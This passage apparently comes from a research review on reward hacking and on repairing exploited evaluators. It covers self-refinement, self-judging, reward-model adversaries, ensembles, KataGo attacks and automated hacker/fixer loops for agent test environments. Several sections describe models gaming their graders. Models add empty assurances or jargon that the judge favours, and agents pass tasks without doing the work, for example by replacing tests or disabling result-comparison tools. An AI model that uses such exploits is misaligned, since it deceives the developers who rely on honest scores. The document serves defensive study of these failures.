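Human behavior suggests how serious this could be. One critic noted that people join cults and adopt crazy ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to do as much thinking as that society, and so come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner conceded that such ideas may be more common than he had assumed, but maintained that this didn't affect his main point and that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts.

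Turner also conceded that an agent could safely maximize the output of a grader that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else, because such a grader can't be fooled. He limited his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves, which are the ones that make a capable agent useful.

### A model that revises its own essays

Experiments have so far tested only part of this argument. In the ones below, developers built a loop that changes text, code or a model's weights to raise a grader's score, regardless of what the model inside the loop cares about, if anything. These experiments can therefore show whether such a loop exploits a judge that runs on the same model, but not how an agent that cared about the result would behave.

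In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a language model criticized the essay and rated it from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it. Both copies were GPT-3.5 in some runs and GPT-4 in others. Three human raters with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same rubric.

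With GPT-3.5, the judge soon rated the essays much higher than people did. In the last round, the human ratings fell while the judge's ratings stayed level. The human and judge ratings kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also rated its essays higher than people did, but the human ratings rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share the same weaknesses, which drive the essay toward a "shared adversarial example". One of their controls makes this doubtful. They had another copy of the model rate each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback, and its ratings stayed close to the human ones. If the essay alone had been an adversarial example, it should have fooled this copy too, so the judge's inflated ratings must have depended on the conversation as well.

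The experiment also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The judge's ratings diverged from the human ones when both saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more with three rounds than with one. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Using the same model for both roles was therefore not enough to cause the problem, and giving the judge a fresh context may prevent much of it. The experiment doesn't show whether a different model would have been a better judge.

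### Training on one's own verdicts

Training can optimize against a model's judgment much harder than five rounds of revision can. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school arithmetic by asking it whether each of its own answers was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The judge always used the model's current weights, so it changed along with the policy.

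At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the model was rewarded for matching the true answers. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions contained more and more empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over.

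Accuracy also peaked and then declined in runs that used fixed judges from two other model families. Averaging the model's own verdict with those of three other models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the late collapse.

Showing the judge the true answer on just 1% of the problems nearly did prevent it. The use of logarithms may help explain why so few were enough. Suppose an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 when the judge doesn't know the answer. When the judge does know it, the probability falls from 0.99 for an honest solution to 0.00001 for a wrong one with an assurance. The average effect on the reward is then

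0.99 × log(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 × log(0.00001/0.99) ≈ 0.094 − 0.115 = −0.021

The policy loses more on the 1% than it gains on the other 99%. With a reward between 0 and 1, this would not happen, because the policy could lose at most 1 on each known problem.

### When a model's own judgment is good enough

An agent that searches against its own judgment can also make large, real gains. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program that controls a shopping agent in WebShop, a simulated online store. The program decides, for example, which information the agent keeps and how it responds to a failed product search. Each search for a better program lasted 40 rounds and had no access to the true rewards, which measure how well a purchase matches the customer's request.

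They compared three ways of scoring the programs. In the first, the model that wrote the programs scored them after reading records of what the agent did. In the second, a separate judge scored them with a fixed rubric. In the third, the separate judge's code was itself the product of a search, which used clothing purchases with known rewards. The table gives average true rewards over five searches of each kind. "Best generated" is the best program the search produced, whether or not it was selected.

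| Scorer | Start | Selected program | Best generated | Selected program on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.304 | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| Separate judge, fixed rubric | 0.306 | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.701 |
| Separate judge, improved on known rewards | 0.315 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.792 |

The model doubled the true reward by scoring its own programs. It also selected well, since the program it kept was only 0.012 worse than the best one it had generated. The separate judges did better mainly because the searches they guided produced better programs. The results don't show that a judge is better just because it is separate, since these judges gave the model written diagnoses as well as scores, and the best judge had learned from true rewards.

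On a second task, pushing a block onto a target, the model's own judgment worked about as well as the fixed rubric. Programs selected by self-scoring covered 63% of the target on average, and those selected with the rubric covered 62%.

These searches ended while the score was still a useful guide. The arithmetic training had also looked safe for a long time, so 40 good rounds don't guarantee that the next few hundred would have been good too.

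### Separate judges and professional opinion

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that rewrite an agent's instructions to improve its score. In one case, the agent searched contracts for faulty clauses and explained what was wrong with each one. A judge from the same model family, with its own prompt, checked whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's.

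The search found that the judge favored certain technical terms. It changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying faulty clauses. These percentages are rough because the test sets of this kind had fewer than 20 cases each and Wahi reports single runs.

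In another system, the search rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code, on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to reference ratings. One candidate replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for everything. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search kept the candidate. An agent that can revise its own standards could go wrong in a similar way if it accepted every revision that improved some measure of its judgment.

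*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) used patent applications to study how well a judge's advice serves a professional, which neither of the previous cases shows. An agent drafted each application and revised it over four rounds, either with a report from a separate judge or with only a request to improve it. The table gives the judge's average scores out of 10 for nine inventions.

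| Drafting model | First draft | Revised without reports | Revised with reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extensive reasoning | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

The reports raised the scores given by the judge that wrote them, but asking for improvements without a report produced 70% of that gain for one model and about half for the other.

A patent attorney then scored drafts independently, which gave 22 comparisons with the judge.

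| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure (how fully the draft describes the invention) | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the legal claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to a patent examiner's objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

A judge that rates every draft 1.85 points too high can still guide revision, because the ranking stays the same. Low correlations with the attorney's ratings are a bigger problem. On resilience, for instance, the judge's preference for one draft over another barely predicted the attorney's. The low correlation for legal claims may be less serious, since the judge and attorney differed by only 0.32 points on average. The drafts were probably too similar on this measure to rank meaningfully.

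The overall correlation of 0.72 also doesn't show how much of the gain from revision was real, because it measures agreement across a set of drafts, while revision selects for whatever the judge scores highly. Koike-Akino and colleagues caution that a higher score from the judge doesn't establish an improvement by professional standards.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

A model may accept its own wrong answers even when it can find the right ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judge its own arithmetic answers, then trained it to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model had to answer in a short format with little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

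Other models accepted more of the wrong answers too. The first row of this table is the original model acting as judge.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion weights | 65% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |

Training against the model's own judgment had therefore found errors that other judges share. Checking with a different model would have caught some of these errors, but not most.

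The damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then the acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am

The gap can't be larger than 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. In the short format, the limit was 79 percentage points and the measured gap reached 74. When the model could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy, so the limit was 16 points and the gap reached only 9.

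When the judge solved the same problems independently, it got about 93% right. Yet when Zhou told it to recompute each answer before giving a verdict, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, apparently because seeing the proposed answer influenced its calculation. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the proposed answer. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only exact matches will accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. When Zhou used this kind of verdict as the reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout training.

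The method only works for answers that a program can compare exactly, so it wouldn't carry over directly to essays or long plans. It resembles the check that an agent wanting diamonds would spend effort on, and shows that such a check can work even when the same model does the checking. But Zhou imposed the check, and no one has tested whether an agent that cared about being right would choose it unprompted.

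## What changes if the evaluator is repaired as the search goes on?

Attack papers usually freeze the target network, so an attacker can keep querying the same network. Developers who notice an agent exploiting an evaluator can retrain the evaluator, fix its code or add a second one. How much this helps depends on whether they do it in time and whether the repair also removes errors they haven't seen.

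### Most repairs arrive after the search

An agent might draft 16 software fixes and submit the one the evaluator scores highest. This search ends before anyone can label the drafts, so the evaluator stays the same throughout. Repairing it afterward protects later tasks but not the current one.

When a training run or program search lasts for days, developers can pause it, correct the evaluator, and continue. The old error may still affect the search, though. In a program search, an exploit that scored 0.95 before the repair keeps that score and keeps producing offspring until the search rescores it. A policy that has learned to submit empty answers keeps submitting them until training with the new scores makes them rare.

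One proposal, from an online discussion of FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, is to undo part of the search. Developers train the policy for a while, ask people to label its new outputs, and retrain the reward model on those labels. They then return the policy to its earlier weights and repeat the same stretch of training with the new reward model. If they move on only when people approve of the results, the policy they keep should rarely have been rewarded for exploiting the reward model. This would take more labels than ordinary training, and the number of extra labels would measure how much labeling work the evaluator's weaknesses add.

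### A little more optimization for each round of labels

In the same discussion, one reader questioned whether evaluators need to withstand attack at all. The reader accepted that enough optimization will defeat any fixed reward model, but argued that developers never have to optimize that far against a single version. They can optimize a little more after each round of human labels, then use the next round to correct the errors that the policy can now reach. Developers deploy the policy and can throw the reward model away, so the reward model's errors on outputs that the policy never comes near do no harm.

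On this view, a reward model reduces the number of labels people have to provide. People could in principle grade every output themselves, and an exploitable reward model saves them less of that work than a robust one.

A rough calculation shows how much repairing the evaluator could help. Suppose the evaluator is reliable enough to pick the best of 16 outputs. After each round, developers train the policy to write outputs like the winners, then retrain the evaluator on what the policy now writes. Ten rounds can make an output up to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely as it was at the start, even though each version of the evaluator was only used to pick the best of 16. Gao and colleagues found that reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than guessing. The table shows how many comparisons ten rounds would take if the first takes 2,000 and each later round takes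 a fixed percentage more than the one before.

| Increase per round | Comparisons for ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 227,000 |
| 100% | 2,046,000 |

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether labels get more expensive as the policy improves. A defender of FAR.AI's position expected them to. The defender argued that training on human feedback has so far mostly brought out abilities that language models already have, which takes few labels. Teaching a model to do something better than any human would take many more training steps, and people might not be able to label outputs fast enough to keep up. The defender added that developers dislike collecting labels during training and do as little of it as they can.

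The reader answered that larger models have so far needed fewer labels, and asked why that trend should reverse. A policy also doesn't need to be clever to exploit a reward model, so the problem should show up early, make products worse, and give companies a commercial reason to fix it. This argument is plausible when the exploit produces empty answers or gibberish, but less so when it produces answers that look good to the people paying for them.

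More labels also can't correct the labelers. If h is the label a person would give an output, then

s − q = (s − h) + (h − q)

Retraining on human labels shrinks the gap between the reward model and human judgment, but not the gap between human judgment and the actual quality of an answer. Even a reward model that predicts people perfectly gives a high score to an answer that misleads them, and a search will favor such answers once there are no easier errors left to exploit. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they used a large judge model as the standard. Their policy learned to write refusals that the judge rated highly.

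The defender worried most that a temporary error in the evaluator could reward bad behavior long enough for the policy to develop a tendency that later corrections only teach it to hide. Neither side had evidence on how often this happens. The defender also thought current reward models were unreliable even near the policy's usual outputs, and the optimistic argument requires them to be reliable only there.

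The argument applies only when the stakes are low, meaning that no single mistake matters much and later labels can correct the policy. An evaluator that has to block irreversible actions must never pass a very bad one, because a correction in the next round would come too late.

### Training on the errors that a search finds

Developers can save labels by searching for an evaluator's errors before the agent does. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) did this with no new labels. They wanted to find good designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, using a fixed record of past designs and their measured results. A network trained on such a record overrates many unfamiliar designs, and a search can exploit these errors.

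Their method attacks the network throughout its training. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take some designs from the record.
2. Alter each one with 50 gradient steps that raise the network's current prediction.
3. Adjust the network so that it fits the recorded results, predicts lower values for the altered designs, and predicts higher values for the recorded ones.

The network f minimizes

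½ · E[(f(x) − y)²] + α · (E[f(x′)] − E[f(x)])

where x is a recorded design, y its measured result, x′ the altered version, and E an average. The last term stops the network from simply lowering all its predictions.

Nobody measures the altered designs, so this training lowers the predictions for good ones along with bad ones. The network still overrates unfamiliar designs if α is too small, but too large an α lowers predictions outside the record so much that the search stays where it started. Trabucco and colleagues let training adjust α to keep the average prediction for altered designs within a set margin of the average for recorded ones. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region that the attacks in training already covered. They prove that, with a large enough α and under several assumptions about the network, its predictions for the designs a search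 finds don't exceed the true values on average.

Across seven design problems, the method averaged 0.985 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.750 for the same kind of search against an ordinary network. It was the only method tested that beat the best recorded design on every problem. The gains came mostly from problems with many dimensions. On a problem with DNA sequences only eight letters long, search against the ordinary network did slightly better (0.977 against 0.945), though chance could explain the difference.

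These results overstate how well each method would work for an agent that acts on a single plan. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the reported figure is the true value of the best one, so a method could score well even if the other 127 were useless.

#### An adversary that writes training examples

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* applies the idea to text, where developers can't improve an answer by small gradient steps. It trains a separate policy, the adversary, to write answers that one reward model likes and another dislikes. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the second, the adversary earns

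R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers. With λ at around 10, the second model's dislike counts for much more than the first model's approval. The researchers keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each with a good ordinary answer to the same question, mark the ordinary one as better, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they attack the new one.

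The adversary was much better at finding errors than a policy that only seeks a high score. The table shows how often human judges agreed that the answer the reward model preferred was the worse of the two.

| Reward model under attack | Policy trained too long on the score | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

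This lets developers find errors before an ordinary training run reaches them. But labelling without people would produce some wrong labels, because for the two Nemotron models, the judges didn't consider the adversary's answer worse in about a fifth of cases.

After two rounds of repair, this time on smaller reward models with 8 billion weights, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. The best quality they reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test made of ordinary answers, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

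The two rounds tripled the computing time for the whole procedure, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversary's answers resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them. A third round brought little further gain, but a different attack might still have found errors in the reward model. Li and colleagues' hardened judge, for example, resisted the old strings but accepted some new ones.

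### Several evaluators at once

The adversary exploits disagreement between reward models, and developers can use the same disagreement as a defense. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to their variance. The example below uses a penalty of half the variance.

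| Output | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Exploit that fools four | 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | 7.6 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Averaging the scores selects the first exploit over the honest answer, while the two cautious rules reject it. No rule that uses only these scores can reject the second exploit without also rejecting an excellent answer.

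Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues measured quality with a larger reward model. With best-of-n, the cautious rules showed no over-optimization even at 12,500 samples, but averaging the reward models' scores did lead to over-optimization when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or about 75% higher with the wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules delayed over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

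This protection is weaker the more often all the evaluators make the same error. Suppose each of five evaluators overrates a certain kind of output one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same output once in 100,000 outputs. If instead one in 20 of each evaluator's errors comes from something they all share, such as a mistake in the training data, all five are wrong together about once in 200 outputs. A search strong enough to find outputs that rare will exploit the shared errors, and the evaluators' agreement will make the result look trustworthy.

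Shared errors seem to be common. Tian and colleagues' five predictors would all have learned the same wrong positions on the Wall task, and Zhou's judges from three model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. On a robot-body problem in Trabucco and colleagues' experiments, gradient search did better against several networks at once than against one, but its best result was 0.48, below the 0.57 of the best design already in the record. Training five copies on the same data protects mainly against errors that come from random initialization and data order. Evaluators that use different data or check answers in different ways should share fewer errors, though they will still share the errors of the people who set the standard.

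### Repairing a Go program

The hardest published test of repeated repair comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, combines tree search with a network that estimates the chance of winning from each position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, which stayed fixed throughout the training.

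The first adversary trained against KataGo received 0.13% as much training as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without tree search. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After a rule was added to prevent this, the attack was repeated, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but it otherwise played poorly and lost to amateurs. Human experts could learn the trick and use it.

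*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defenses. In the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-made ring positions to its training games. In the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In the third, they replaced the network's architecture with a vision transformer, in case the old architecture caused the weakness. For the last column, they retrained an adversary against each defended program. The defended programs examined about 65,000 positions per move and played at least as well as top humans.

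| Defense | Wins by the original adversary | Wins by a retrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few percent | 42% |
| New architecture | 2.5% | 78% |

The defenses did help, since the undefended program had lost 72% of its games even when it examined 10 million positions per move. But most of the new attacks used rings again. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human player. The network apparently learned each variation separately.

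KataGo's developer explained why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and the stones inside it can be alive, dead or undecided. The comment lists about ten such features, which would make about a thousand kinds of ring even if each feature had only two possible values. Rings also rarely appear when KataGo practices against itself. Once an adversary wins with one or two kinds, its training doesn't push it to find the rest, so each repair fixes only the kinds it used. One adversary found a weakness that didn't involve rings. It exploited a rule that almost never affects a game, and the developer suspected that KataGo had learned to ignore that rule.

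There is little later evidence. The Chinese news article *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing chaotic, apparently incompetent moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone advantage. This fits the idea that developers haven't fully removed the weakness, though a livestream remark isn't a controlled test.

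#### How Go differs from repairing an evaluator

The Go results may overstate how hard it is to repair most evaluators. The adversary was trained only to beat one particular program, whereas an agent can also raise its score by doing good work. In the reward-model experiments, a policy that only sought a high score found far fewer errors than a dedicated adversary did. One of the later Go adversaries also trained for more than 1,000 GPU-days against a target that didn't change. Developers watching such an attack could have updated the target during that time.

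In other ways, Go favors the defender. An adversary can only place a stone or pass, the rules determine who won, and KataGo plays far better than humans. A judge of essays faces an unlimited range of inputs, has less reliable training labels, and may be less skilled than the author. Results from Go therefore can't tell us how often an agent will get past a repaired evaluator, but they do show that an evaluator's success against every known attack is weak evidence that it will withstand the next one, even with perfect labels.

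### A repair loop for agent environments

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues automated both attacking and repairing the test environments that developers use to train and evaluate agents. Ordinary programs score the agents' work in these environments by checking, for example, whether a piece of software now works. In an audit of 1,860 tasks, they had found that agents could pass at least 409 (22%) without doing the work.

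Each scorer is first moved into a separate workspace that receives only the agent's finished files, so the agent can't edit the scorer directly. A language model called the hacker then looks for a way to pass without completing the task. A second model, called the fixer, repairs the scorer or restricts which files reach it, and the hacker attacks again. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds.

A fixer could block every exploit by rejecting everything, so each repair has to pass three checks. A reviewer confirms that it hasn't changed the task or removed a useful test. Known honest solutions must still pass. Finally, a model that hasn't seen the scorer solves the task from scratch, and its solution has to pass too. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions but withheld a file that a new honest solution needed. The last check caught this, and the fixer corrected it.

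The hacker and fixer were relatively weak models, mainly GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers then tested the repaired tasks with stronger models. The table shows Claude Opus 5's single-attempt success rates on 102 command-line tasks.

| | Original | Separate workspace | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
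| Attack with the scorer's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The repairs held up fairly well against a stronger model that couldn't see the scorer, but much less well against one that could. Two other strong models showed the same pattern. Before the loop, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks across three collections without hints. After the loop, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68%).

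Opus 5's attacks succeeded 63.1% of the time on average, but the rate differed sharply between tasks. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of tasks, and on those tasks about 88% of its attacks worked. If every task had been equally exploitable, it would have succeeded at least once on about 95% of them. The loop seems to have made some tasks almost impossible to exploit while leaving others nearly as exploitable as before. Developers could test each task after repair and drop the ones that are still exploitable from training.

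Repeated repair did better than a single repair. When the fixer saw up to 15 successful attacks at once and made one repair, with the same three checks, attacks made with the code visible still succeeded 83.3% of the time. An attack on the repaired version can reveal a weakness that the earlier flaws had hidden. On one task, the fixer stopped the hacker from replacing the tests, and the hacker then disabled the tool that compared results. The single repair had left that tool exposed.

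Most of the gain came early. With the code visible, Opus 5's success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, or almost 10 points per round, but by only about 0.8 points per round in the last five.

The loop rejected few honest solutions on the command-line tasks, where the honest success rate fell by about two points. Without the three checks, that rate would have fallen to 71.2%, and successful attacks with the code visible would have dropped by less than six more points. On SETA, a collection of 155 automatically generated tasks, the honest success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell more, from 92.5% to 84.5%.

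These results may not carry over fully to learned evaluators. A programmer can fix a flaw in a scorer's code without affecting anything else, but retraining a network may change its score for any output, so checking known honest solutions after each repair would be useful for a reward model too. The loop also relied on another language model to identify exploits, so it could miss any that fooled that model.

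### How far ahead repair has to be

Repair can leave some errors in the evaluator, as long as finding them would take more searching than the agent will do next. This is fairly easy to achieve when an agent picks the best of 16 answers, but very hard in a training run with millions of scored outputs.

Most of the work of repairing an evaluator is finding its errors. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Developers therefore need some advantage over the agent in the search for errors. The reward-model adversary could use a second reward model's scores, and the hacker in the repair loop could read the scorer's code. When Zeng and colleagues removed the hacker's access to the code, the repaired scorers let through 91.2% of the attacks Opus 5 made with the code visible, up from 63.1%.

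The number of related errors each repair removes matters even more. If an evaluator has 1,000 errors of one kind and each round removes one, 990 remain after ten rounds. If each round removes half of those that remain, about one is left. Repairing the Go program's errors on rings was close to the first case. Zhou replaced a judge's impression of an answer with an independent calculation of it, which is closer to the second case because it blocks a whole class of errors without anyone having to find each one.

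To tell these cases apart, developers have to measure how much search a new attack needs, because all the defended Go programs looked safe against the old attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the program from the nine rounds. When the program examined 256 positions per move, the adversary won over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the unrepaired program. When the program examined 4,096 positions per move, the adversary was still winning only 4% of games after 1,401 GPU-days. The repairs therefore gave a great deal of protection at the higher setting but almost none at the lower one. A developer who has measured how much search it takes to exploit an evaluator can limit the next search to well below that amount.
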